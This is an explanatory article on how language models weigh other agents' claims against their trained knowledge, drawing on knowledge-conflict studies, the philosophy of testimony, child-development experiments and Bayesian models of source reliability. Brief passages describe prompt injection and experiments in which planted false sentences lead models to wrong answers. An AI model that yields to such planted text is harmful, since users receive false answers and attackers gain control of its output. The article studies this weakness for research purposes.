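# Epistemic vigilance in language models: weighing another agent's testimony against their own knowledge

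## A model's own knowledge and another agent's claim

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the text before it. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which stores a great deal of information about the world in the network's numerical weights, or parameters. The model can then answer many questions without looking anything up. People use such models to search, get advice and write software, and increasingly run them as agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps and exchange messages with other programs. An agent constantly reads what others have written, such as a user's remark, a web page or a report from another AI agent. Some of this contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model is only sometimes the one that is right. Cognitive scientists use the term epistemic vigilance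 for the ability to judge whether to believe what others communicate.

People face the same problem. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other people for most of what they know. The researchers expect that people may come to rely on AI agents that rely on other AI agents. A false claim could then pass through several models before a person sees it.

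### What a model knows and what it reads

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its trained weights alone, with no supporting text in the prompt. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 openly available models on completing sentences such as "The capital of Hungary is", covering six kinds of fact. In the Pythia family of research models, the version with 160 million parameters got 13% right and the version with 12 billion got 53%. A model from the newer Ministral-3 family reached 78%. The smaller Pythia models scored zero when asked who wrote a given book. A statement that contradicts what one model knows may therefore be new information to another, so experimenters studying contradiction need to check first that the model had its own answer.

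A model's context is the text it receives when answering. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) includes in it the user's prompts, the earlier dialogue and documents retrieved by search. When several agents work together, the context also includes the other agents' messages.

The software around the model joins the instructions, the question, the documents and the messages into a single text, which the model processes as a whole. A human listener usually gets a voice and a face along with a claim, and has often known the speaker for years, whereas the model gets only text. Markers that the software inserts can show where a user's turn begins, which gives some evidence of where the words came from. But whoever wrote a paragraph may also have written the line attributing it to a medical database. The model can judge a speaker only by such labels, by the message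 itself, and by what it learned in training about similar speakers.

### Testimony, argument and evidence

Testimony is a claim that another agent, human or artificial, makes to a listener. Philosophers use the term much more broadly than courts do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* applies it whenever one person tells another something.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a stricter definition from the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, under which the statement must be evidence for what it states, the speaker must be competent to make it, and the audience must need evidence on the matter. Critics reply that someone who announces that humans spontaneously combust all the time has still testified, even if the listener knows the speaker is hopeless on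 the subject and learns nothing. The critics' broader notion is the useful one for language models, because a model receiving a claim has to find out whether the speaker is competent, and a definition that admitted only competent speakers would assume the answer.

Some philosophers deny that AI systems have communicative intentions, which raises doubt about whether a machine can testify at all. Jennifer Lackey's account offers a way around this problem by separating speaker testimony, in which a speaker reasonably intends to convey some information, from hearer testimony, in which a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying it. A message from an AI agent can be testimony in the hearer's sense whether or not the agent has communicative intentions.

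A listener who accepts a bare assertion relies on the speaker's authority. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Testimony and Argumentation* (Sperber, 2001) explains that when a speaker gives reasons, the listener can inspect them, and good reasons can convince a listener who has no confidence in the speaker. In Sperber's extreme case, a recognised liar, whose word nobody would take, can still convince an audience of a mathematical truth by presenting a clear proof. Similarly, an agent that tells a model that 391 is not a prime number has made a bare assertion. If the agent adds that 391 is 17 times 23, the model can check the multiplication without having to trust the agent.

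A lot of what looks like evidence in a message falls between the two. An agent might write that a survey of 4,000 patients supports its claim. Unless the model can open the survey, it has to take the agent's word both that the survey exists and for what it found.

### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between a model's context and its parametric knowledge, or between two pieces of context. Xu and colleagues also include contradictions within a model's parametric knowledge.

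A document in a model's prompt can contradict what the model learned in training. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services, while a document in the prompt reports that Matt Garman took over in June 2024. Xu and colleagues attribute such conflicts mainly to changes in the world since training and to misinformation in the context, which is sometimes planted on purpose. The usual remedies for stale knowledge don't solve the problem. Retrieval gives the model fresh documents but leaves the weights unchanged, so it inherently produces conflicts. Editing individual facts in the weights can leave the model inconsistent, and further training is expensive and can make it forget other things.

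Conflicts can arise within the context itself, when two documents or two agents disagree. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) tested seven models on 5,781 samples of such conflicts, which ranged from plain misinformation to differences of date, detail or viewpoint. The models often failed to resolve the conflicts, and they leaned towards whichever evidence came earlier in the text. Among several agents, that would favour whoever spoke first.

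A model gives different answers to similar questions, mainly because its training data contained conflicting information (*Where Knowledge Collides*, 2026). This makes it harder to study conflicts between a model's knowledge and another agent's claim. If two wordings of a question produce two answers, the model has no single "own knowledge" to compare with the claim, and an experiment that uses only one wording may record an answer that depends on that wording.

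Most research on models and testimony tests whether models follow the context in their prompt or their memory from training. Early results conflict. Liu and Roth list studies in which models relied on memory and others in which they followed the retrieved documents. In one study, models did both. They readily accepted a coherent passage that contradicted their memory when it was the only evidence in the prompt, but favored memory when the prompt held evidence for each answer. Whether models trust memory or context is probably too coarse a question. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the wording of the question could shift the outcome by tens of percentage points within a single model.

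### Probability, odds and log-odds

Log-odds are a more suitable scale than probability for measuring how much a claim changes a model's confidence in an answer. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.2 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.1 |
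| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +4.6 |

A log-odds shift is the change in the log-odds a model gives an answer when a claim for that answer is added to the prompt. It uses logarithms because each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Evidence that multiplies the odds by nine always adds 2.2 to the log-odds. It raises a listener's probability for the answer from 10% to 50%, or from 50% to 90%, but from 90% only to 98.8%. The last change is much smaller in percentage points, though the evidence is equally strong each time.

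### The running example

A model is answering a four-option question and gives option X a 10% chance. Another agent then says that the answer is X. What chance should the model now give X?

"Believe" here refers to the probability the model gives an answer. A model with no idea would give each of the four options 25%, so one that gives X 10% already leans against it. The log-odds of X are then −2.2, however the model divides the other 90%. It might give 85% to one other answer, in which case the agent is contradicting a definite view, or 30% to each of the other three, in which case the model hardly has a view.

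The model most needs to know how often the agent says X when X is right and how often it says X when X is wrong. An overall accuracy figure can't replace these two rates, because an agent that answers X to every question provides no information, however often X is correct. Given both rates, the model can calculate its new probability for X.

The hard part is estimating the rates for a particular speaker on a particular occasion. According to Sperber and colleagues (2010) in *Epistemic Vigilance*, a reliable informant must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it with this audience. Both vary with the topic and the circumstances. In their example, Joan can generally be trusted about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. So in the running example, it matters whether the agent is good at this sort of question, whether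 it gains anything if the model answers X, and where its answer came from. If the agent is a second copy of the same model, it may share the first copy's mistakes, so its agreement or disagreement is less informative than an outsider's.

Often the model knows none of this, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether a listener in that position may believe the speaker. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these can't all rest on further testimony. Non-reductionists, who trace theirs to Thomas Reid, hold that a listener may believe what people say unless there are reasons for doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case against each view. Against reductionism, a traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, despite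 having almost no evidence about the stranger. Against non-reductionism, a reader who believes an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, merely because nothing counts against the claim, seems gullible.

The dispute matters less to the running example than one might expect. Even non-reductionists hold that a listener loses the right to believe a claim when they have an unanswered reason to think it false, and a model that gives X only a 10% probability already has such a reason. On either position, the model can't simply adopt X on a stranger's word and has to weigh its own reasons against the evidence the claim provides.

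### Two errors

A model can go wrong by accepting a false claim over its own correct knowledge, or by rejecting a true claim that would have corrected an error.

A model that always yields to another agent's claims will accept false ones. Fouilhé and colleagues put the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" before a question about Poland's capital, and did the same for 218 countries, using 47,299 prompts in all. Without the false sentence, models with at least 1.4 billion parameters gave the correct capital for at least 85% of countries. With it, the 31 models tested gave the correct capital only 30% of the time on average. These models are small by current standards, the largest having 32 billion parameters. A model that answers "London" may be going along with the text rather than changing its estimate of the facts, but the user gets the wrong city either way. Attackers can exploit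 the same weakness by planting text where a model will read it, a technique called prompt injection.

A model that never accepts claims contradicting its own knowledge will be wrong about anything that has changed since training. Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model trained before that final has good grounds for naming Argentina as the current champions. If a user tells it that Spain won and it rejects the claim, it will keep giving the wrong answer until someone retrains it, and the better it learned the old fact, the more confident it will be.

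Sperber sets out the general problem as a small game between a speaker and a listener:

| | Listener trusts | Listener distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker truthful | Both gain | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |
| Speaker untruthful | Speaker gains, listener loses | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |

The speaker's payoff depends only on whether the listener trusts, not on whether the message is true. A listener who always trusts therefore invites deception, because speakers who notice the habit no longer have to fear being caught. Never trusting protects a listener from lies, but the listener also gives up everything it could have learned, and in the football case it answers wrongly as a result. Sperber concludes that listeners do best to match their trust to how trustworthy the speaker is in that situation, and that no method of doing so is failsafe. The table is about lies,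 but an honest mistake harms a trusting listener just as much.

Research on language models has often addressed only one of the two errors. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) describes one body of work that tries to make models rely only on the context they receive, and another that treats the context as something that may be misleading. Either approach can suit a particular product, since a tool that summarises contracts should report what the contract says, and a fact-checker should not repeat the article it is checking. But a general assistant receives the sentence about London and the sentence about Spain in the same way, and both contradict what it learned.

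## Epistemic vigilance: checking the speaker and checking the message

A listener trying to tell the false sentence about Poland's capital from the true one about the football final can consider who makes each claim (source vigilance) and what each claim says (content vigilance). Sperber and colleagues argue that people routinely do both, using mental abilities that evolved alongside human communication.

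### Why trust needs vigilance

Sperber and colleagues think deception is a greater danger to listeners than honest mistakes. Other people are wrong about as often as the listener is, and they know things the listener doesn't, so even blind trust in their competence might benefit the listener. But a speaker can gain from being believed even when the message is false. Speakers and listeners share interests when parents teach their children, but often their interests diverge. People nevertheless communicate constantly, and the researchers infer that listeners judge speakers well enough for both sides to gain on average.

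Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust and is the opposite of blind trust. The researchers compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because they all keep track of where the others are heading, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when someone looks distracted or aggressive.

A listener also has to work out what a speaker means before judging whether it is true. In one of the paper's examples, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner. Andy, who thinks Joan is a badly paid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara replies that Joan has money. If Andy chose the reading that best fitted his beliefs, he would take Barbara to mean only that Joan has some money, as most people do. Instead he interprets the reply as if he were going to accept it, and understands Barbara to mean that Joan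 can easily afford champagne. He then has to decide whether to believe it.

### Checking the speaker

A speaker may be unreliable because she lacks competence or benevolence. Motivational vigilance is the part of source vigilance that weighs a speaker's intentions and incentives. It is more demanding than judging competence, because the listener has to understand that the speaker thinks a claim is false and wants the listener to believe it anyway.

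Children prefer well-meaning speakers before they understand what a liar will do. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009), children as young as three preferred the testimony of a puppet described as kind to that of one described as mean. When they were told that a puppet always lied, three-year-olds still tended to believe it, whereas children of four and over inferred the opposite of what it said. In the last study, a mean puppet didn't want the child to find a sweet. Children began to see through its lies at around four and got better at it over the next two years.

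Children's judgments of competence show a similar change with age. Pasquini (2007) showed children films in which two people named familiar objects, one more accurately than the other, and then gave conflicting names for unfamiliar objects. Four-year-olds trusted the more accurate person even when that person had been right 75% of the time and the other 25%. Three-year-olds did so only when the more accurate person had been right every time, which suggests that a single error was enough to lose their trust.

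*Dealing with conflicting information* (2010) describes a knowledge conflict in young children. An adult hid a toy while the child watched, then told the child that it was somewhere else. Four- and five-year-olds looked where they had seen the toy go, but most three-year-olds followed the adult's word. But Sperber and colleagues cite other experiments in which most three-year-olds trusted what they had seen over several adults who kept giving the same wrong answer.

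These experiments show that children use information about a speaker's character, but not that they can identify a liar without being told. Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, points out that the experimenters had told the children in the puppet studies which speaker was mean or a liar. Adults often lack such information and fall back on general impressions. In a study that Sperber and colleagues describe, people judged the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and their ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows that first impressions are stable, but they could still be wrong.

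### Checking the message

A listener can accept a mathematical proof even from a liar and reject a contradiction even from a trusted friend. Saying "I am mute" aloud also shows that the claim is false. Most claims can't be judged this way, so the listener has to compare them with other beliefs, which may be wrong.

Comparing each claim with everything one knows would take far too long. Sperber and colleagues propose that listeners check a claim against the beliefs that come to mind anyway while they work out what the speaker means. This takes little extra effort, but listeners may miss a clash with a belief that does not come to mind.

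When a claim clashes with a listener's belief, her response depends on how much she trusts the speaker and how firmly she holds the belief. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, she can reject the claim. If she has guessed from Gil's looks that he is in his early twenties, and he says he is 29, she can correct her guess, since he knows his age and she was never sure of it.

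Deciding what to believe is harder when a trusted speaker contradicts a firm belief, because the listener has to give up some trust in the speaker or some confidence in the belief. Suppose she believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom she trusts, says that he is only 22. The listener knows that medical training takes many years, so she must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. She keeps her belief about medical training because it is the firmest of the three. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest revision that restores coherence. Choosing what to revise usually takes conscious thought unless one option is clearly better.

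The listener can also ask for reasons, and a speaker who expects resistance may offer them unasked. In another of the paper's examples, Barbara thinks that Steve has a new girlfriend, and Andy doubts it. She mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy will probably take her word for the visits, and once he considers them, the girlfriend seems more likely to him too. Sperber and his coauthor Hugo Mercier have argued that human reasoning exists mainly to produce arguments that can persuade vigilant listeners and to evaluate the arguments of others.

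Vasilyeva, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Information and Misinformation during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, measured both checks together in 1,791 adults from six countries. Each participant rated 36 medical claims from the media, half of them false, from 1 (very confident it is false) to 5 (very confident it is true). The researchers attributed the same claim to a doctor for some participants and to a politician, a religious leader or social media for others. True claims averaged 3.64 and false ones 2.44. The source mattered much less, as claims from doctors averaged 3.23 and claims from social media 2.97. Attributing a claim to a doctor made people more inclined to believe it whether it was true or false. Some of the gap between true and false claims may reflect memory, since participants could already have heard the news confirm or debunk them.

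### Do people first believe whatever they understand?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people accept every idea as they understand it, and that rejecting one takes an extra step. He traced this view to the philosopher Spinoza. Descartes had held that people can understand an idea first and judge it afterwards. If Spinoza was right, content vigilance can begin only after a person has believed the claim. Interrupting people as they process a claim should then make them mistake false claims for true ones, but not the reverse.

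In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested this on 35 students who thought they were learning Hopi vocabulary. A screen showed a sentence with an invented word, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", and then the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone sounded just afterwards, and the student had to press a button. The students later had to say which sentences were true. A second experiment replaced the sentences with videos of smiling men, and told participants whether each man was really happy.

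Sperber and colleagues object to the choice of sentences. They argue that nothing follows from learning that a sentence about an invented word is false, so a reader has no reason to make the effort to remember it. They report that Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran a similar experiment with sentences that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance.

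Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, raised a related objection, that Gilbert's participants had no knowledge to check the sentences against. They repeated the procedure with 36 psychology students and claims about the real world. People confidently reject some of the false claims, such as "Soft soap is edible", but are unsure about others, such as "Toothpaste contains sulfur".

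| Experiment | What participants had to classify | Correct without interruption | Correct with interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert and colleagues, invented words | True sentences | 55% | 58% |
| | False sentences | 55% | 35% |
| Gilbert and colleagues, smiling faces | Sincere smiles | 60% | 65% |
| | False smiles | 65% | 35% |
| Richter and colleagues, real facts | False claims, weak prior beliefs | 55% | 45% |
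| | False claims, strong prior beliefs | 83% | 79% |

Gilbert's asymmetry is clear in both of his experiments. In the experiment with faces, it appeared even when participants learned a smile was false before seeing it. But each student in the vocabulary experiment saw only two interrupted false sentences, so the percentages are based on little data. Richter and colleagues found the same effect for claims their participants knew little about. For claims participants knew to be false, the drop was only four percentage points and narrowly missed statistical significance. Prior knowledge clearly helped, though it may not have protected people completely.

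In a further experiment, Richter and colleagues asked people only whether words were spelled correctly. People had more trouble answering "yes" when the word belonged to a false sentence, even though the task didn't involve judging truth. They had apparently rejected the sentence without trying to. Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019), in *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, found that Gilbert's effect reverses for implausible claims: people more often mistake true claims for false ones. Spinoza's account, as Gilbert interprets it, rules out this reversal.

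Default belief also has a conceptual problem. If people examined claims only when the circumstances called for it, they would need some way to notice those circumstances, and Sperber and colleagues ask how they could do so without already being vigilant. People do seem to accept claims by default, but mainly when they know little about a subject and have no use for the answer.

### Does a listener need positive reasons?

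Even if people did believe by default, they might be wrong to do so. David Hume, the source of the reductionist view, thought that we are justified in trusting testimony because we have often found that it matches the facts. The contemporary reductionist Elizabeth Fricker holds that a true belief acquired from a speaker counts as knowledge only if true beliefs acquired through perception or inference justify accepting the speaker's word. This standard is demanding because people have personally checked very little of what others have told them. Almost everyone, for example, knows their own date of birth only from testimony.

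Thomas Reid, by contrast, thought that God had given people both a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear. C. A. J. Coady likens relying on testimony to relying on one's own senses. He and other anti-reductionists also argue that speakers must generally be truthful, because words could never have acquired stable, shared meanings if most statements were false. This argument supports a presumption in favor of speakers in general, but gives much weaker support for believing a particular salesman's claim about a product.

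Some philosophers, including Fricker in later work, look for a middle position. People's actual habits of trust include some vigilance and seem to serve them well, so those habits are probably a reasonable guide to how people ought to trust.

A language model has particular difficulty meeting Fricker's standard. Most of its knowledge rests on testimony, because it came from training text that people wrote. If the model could trust a speaker only on grounds independent of testimony, it would have little to use beyond what it can calculate or observe through software tools. Reid's presumption is easier to satisfy, but it can't settle a knowledge conflict. In most such conflicts, the model is weighing the testimony of the people who wrote its training text against that of a new speaker, and the presumption applies equally to both.

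### Honest speakers or vigilant listeners

Michaelian accepts that people watch for deception but denies that this does much good. In the research he reviews, people judging whether a statement is a lie are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They rely on poor cues. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away, yet only five of 46 studies found that liars do this more than truth-tellers, and six found that they do it less. Training and police experience hardly help. Michaelian favors the psychologist Timothy Levine's explanation that most liars give nothing away, while a few are so transparent that almost anyone can catch them.

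If listeners are this bad at detecting lies and communication still works, speakers must usually be honest. Michaelian cites evidence, which he admits is limited, that most people rarely lie. He also argues that people have reasons not to lie, since a liar risks her reputation, may feel guilty, and has to suppress the truth while keeping an invented story consistent. On this view, listeners can accept claims by default and scrutinize only speakers who behave oddly. The argument doesn't address how well people judge competence.

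Sperber replied in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. If people expect listeners to catch and remember lies, they will tell fewer of them.

The two sides disagree partly over what counts as vigilance. Michaelian agrees that people often discover lies later, from physical evidence or other witnesses, and that the liar's reputation then suffers. He doesn't call this vigilance, because he reserves the word for detecting a lie as someone tells it. Sperber and colleagues also include the use of reputations and past accuracy. It is still unclear how honest speakers would be if listeners stopped keeping track of who had lied, and this is hard to learn by counting lies among people who know that others keep track.

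Michaelian's reasons for relying on honest speakers apply less well to language models. Someone who plants false text for a model to read may be anonymous and have no reputation to lose. They can easily copy it onto thousands of pages. If the model keeps no memory between conversations, it can't distrust them because of a past deception. The usual penalties for lying still discourage people from writing falsehoods for human readers. But trusting text aimed at the model by default would be risky even if Michaelian is right about people.

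### From human listeners to language models

The main distinctions in *Epistemic Vigilance* can describe a language model's behavior, although there is no reason to assume that the paper's claims about evolution and unconscious mental processes apply to one. A model shows source vigilance if it accepts the same claim more readily from speakers who are likely to be right than from speakers who are incompetent or have a reason to mislead. It shows content vigilance if it accepts claims from the same speaker less readily when they contradict themselves or conflict with well-supported knowledge. Researchers can test for each by changing the speaker or the claim while keeping the other fixed, as Vasilyeva and colleagues did with people.

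Vigilant behavior can have more than one cause. In *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2019), a malevolent informant used an unfamiliar marker or arrow to indicate the empty one of two boxes, and three- and four-year-olds learned to avoid the box it indicated. A child could do this by learning that the sign means "empty", without realizing that anyone was trying to deceive them. A model could likewise learn to discount text that looks like advertising without representing the advertiser's motives. It might then fail when a speaker with the same motives writes in a different style, so one successful test is weak evidence of a general ability.

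It also matters whether vigilance changes the outcome. Michaelian distinguishes looking out for deception from detecting it. A model that warns that a source looks unreliable but then repeats the source's answer as fact has only looked out for deception.

Gilbert's interruption experiments have no obvious equivalent for a model, because a tone doesn't distract it. The results on background knowledge are easier to apply, and suggest testing a model separately on subjects it knows well and subjects it hardly knows. It has little to check a claim against on unfamiliar subjects.

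### Four hard cases

Suppose a model remembers that the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller is 4 grams, and then reads a different figure. The figure is either 3 grams, which is a believable revision, or 40 grams. It comes from either the national medicines regulator or an anonymous forum post.

If the regulator gives 3 grams, the model should accept the new figure, however strongly its training supports the old one. Regulators sometimes lower dose limits, they are in a position to know, and they have no evident reason to mislead. This requires some assurance that the text really came from the regulator.

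**The regulator gives 40 grams.** Here a trusted source contradicts a firm belief. A tenfold increase is far more likely to come from a misplaced decimal point or tampering with the page than from a real change in medical advice. The smallest sensible revision is to distrust this entry but still trust the regulator on other matters. The model should keep 4 grams as its answer, tell the user about the discrepancy and look for another official copy.

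**The forum post gives 3 grams.** The claim fits what the model knows about medicines, but that is only weak support, since a competent deceiver would choose a believable number. The author might be passing on a genuine revision, misremembering, or trying to scare readers off a rival product. The model should stay close to its original belief and look the figure up, without concluding that 3 grams is wrong. The four-year-olds could infer the opposite of what the puppet told them because they knew it always lied, but the model knows nothing like that about the author.

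The forum post's bare claim of 40 grams is easy to reject, but the poster might add a page of pharmacology in support. The model should then check the arithmetic and compare the stated mechanisms with what it knows. Trial results that it can't look up deserve no more trust than the original claim. If the model rejects the claim, we can't tell from that alone whether it was checking the speaker or the message, because either check would have been enough.

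## How far a claim should move a listener

If a listener knows how accurate a source is, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the source's claim should change the listener's belief. Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. In the running example, a model gives option X a 10% chance of being right, and another agent then says the answer is X.

### When the listener knows the source's accuracy

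Suppose the agent names the right one of the four options with probability r, and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If X is right, the agent says X with probability r. If X is wrong, the agent makes a mistake with probability 1 − r, and a third of those mistakes land on X, so it says X with probability (1 − r)/3. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the claim favors X:

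r ÷ ((1 − r)/3) = 3r/(1 − r)

*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) gives a convenient form of Bayes' rule: the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. An agent with r = 70% has a likelihood ratio of 2.1/0.3 = 7. The model's odds of 1 to 9 become 7 to 9, so the probability of X rises from 10% to 7/16, or about 44%.

| Agent's accuracy (r) | Likelihood ratio | Log-odds shift | New probability of X |
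|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | −1.85 | 2% |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 50% | 3 | +1.10 | 25% |
| 70% | 7 | +1.95 | 44% |
| 90% | 27 | +3.30 | 75% |
| 99% | 297 | +5.69 | 97% |

On a four-option question, an agent that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so its claim gives the model no reason to change its answer. An agent that is right 5% of the time does much worse than guessing, so the model should treat its choice of an option as evidence against that option.

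Whether 44% is enough to change the model's answer depends on how the model had divided the remaining probability among the other options. If it had given 85% to option Y, Y falls to 53% and is still the best answer. The agent would need an accuracy of about 74% before X overtook Y. If the model had instead given 30% to each of the other three options, they fall to 19% each and X becomes the best answer.

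The word "accuracy" can mislead here. Easwaran and colleagues note that a reliability of 70% could mean that the source reports a claim 70% of the time when it is true, or that the claim is true 70% of the time when the source reports it. The formula uses the first figure. The second already reflects how often such claims are true, so combining it with the listener's starting odds would count that information twice.

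The formula also assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, but real mistakes often aren't. For example, many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia. If an agent is right 70% of the time about such questions but says "Sydney" whenever it is wrong, its likelihood ratio for Sydney is 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, so its answer raises a 10% chance that Sydney is correct only to 21%. A speaker who profits from a particular answer will also make errors that favor it, and *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication* (Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) extends the Bayesian calculation to cover such motives.

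### When the listener doesn't know it

Usually the model has only a rough idea of how good the agent is. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent is reliable, meaning that it always gives the right answer, and a 40% chance that it guesses among the four options. Out of 1,000 such occasions, the model should expect the following:

| Situation | Occasions | Agent says X |
|---|---|---|
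| Agent reliable, X right | 60 | 60 |
| Agent reliable, X wrong | 540 | 0 |
| Agent guessing, X right | 40 | 10 |
| Agent guessing, X wrong | 360 | 90 |

The agent says X on 160 occasions. X is right on 70 of them, so the probability of X rises to 44%, as it did for an agent known to be 70% accurate. But the agent is reliable on only 60 of the 160, so hearing it say X lowers the probability that it is reliable from 60% to 37.5%.

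An implausible message counts against its speaker because a reliable speaker would seldom send it. By the model's estimate, a reliable agent would say X only 10% of the time, whereas a guesser would say it 25% of the time. If the model had initially given X a probability of 25%, its trust in the agent would have stayed at 60%. At 85%, its trust would have risen to 84%, and at 1% it would have fallen below 6%. The loss of trust also carries over to other subjects on which the model rates the agent as equally reliable. On the next unrelated question, the agent's answer should multiply the odds that the answer is correct by only 3.4, instead of 7. Human participants in an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch likewise lowered their opinion of a source after it reported something unlikely.

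In 2003, the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed this model, in which a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares it with Erik Olsson's 2011 model, in which a source can have any degree of reliability, down to always saying the opposite of the truth. The difference is clearest when a source gives two different answers to the same question. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, that source can't be reliable, so the listener goes back to its original belief, whereas Olsson's model allows that the source may still be right most of the time.

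In both models, the listener judges a source by whether its claims fit what the listener already believes. Merdes and colleagues contrast this with checking a source's past answers against known outcomes, as the makers of a pregnancy test can do. To find out how well the first method works, they simulated a listener that received ten reports from one source about whether a hypothesis was true. The listener began by giving the hypothesis a 50% chance of being true and the source's reports a two-thirds chance of being right. Listeners that revised their trust after every report were barely more accurate in the end than one that never revised it. None of them could recognize a consistent liar, even with Olsson's model, because a listener that begins by trusting the source slightly will believe ten consistent lies.

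The simulated listeners also lost information between reports. After each report, they stored one number for the hypothesis and another for the source, and started from these numbers when the next report arrived. In the table above, though, the two are linked once the agent has spoken, because the agent is probably reliable if X is right and must have been guessing if X is wrong. A listener that keeps only "44%" and "37.5%" loses this link, and its final belief can depend on the order in which it hears the reports. Merdes and colleagues note that a listener can avoid this by recalculating from all the reports each time, which a model could do if the reports are still in its context.

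Judging speakers by plausibility is riskier still when the listener's own belief is wrong. A model that gives Spain a 1% chance of being the current football champions will lose trust in everyone who correctly tells it that Spain won. *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* (Henderson and Gebharter, 2021) shows that the beliefs of Bayesian listeners who start with different views of their sources can move further apart. Implausibility is evidence about a speaker, but it is only as good as the belief that makes the claim seem implausible, a weakness that a record of checked answers doesn't have.

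### Several sources, or one source several times

If three agents with r = 70% each say X, and their mistakes are independent, each claim multiplies the odds of X by 7. Together they multiply the odds by 343, which raises the probability of X from 10% to 97%. If two of the agents are only repeating the first, the model has heard one report three times, so the odds should rise only by a factor of 7 and the probability to 44%.

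Agents are independent here if a mistake by one doesn't make the same mistake by another more likely. Three competent agents will often agree because they are all right, which doesn't weaken their evidence. Copying weakens it quickly. If the second agent copies the first half the time and answers independently otherwise, its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5. A model that finds the same claim on ten websites should therefore look for a common origin, such as a press release, before treating them as ten independent sources.

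Agreement from other agents can also restore trust in an agent that lost it by making an implausible claim, because agents that guess would rarely give the same answer. In the earlier example, each agent has a 60% chance of being reliable and otherwise guesses. When the first agent says X, the chance that it is reliable falls to 37.5%. That chance rises to 72% if a second agent independently says X, and to 84% if a third does too.

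Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call one such result "too odd not to be true". An unlikely report from several independent witnesses can deserve more confidence than a likelier one. Suppose the police have either four suspects or a hundred, all equally likely to be guilty, and each witness has a 60% chance of knowing who did it and otherwise names a suspect at random.

| Independent witnesses who name the same suspect | Chance of guilt, 4 suspects | Chance of guilt, 100 suspects |
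|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 1% |
| 1 | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 94% | 99.6% |

With one witness, the suspect who was more likely at the start is still the more likely culprit. With two witnesses who agree, the order reverses, because two people guessing from a hundred names would rarely pick the same one. This holds only if the witnesses are independent, since two who have talked to each other can easily agree on an odd story.

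### How far people move toward advice

Psychologists usually study advice about numbers. A participant makes an estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) gives an example in which someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and an advisor says 1830. If the guesser changes their answer to 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, a weight of 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have given the right answer.

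In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, an effect the paper calls egocentric discounting. They suggest this happens because people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's. They also found that an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

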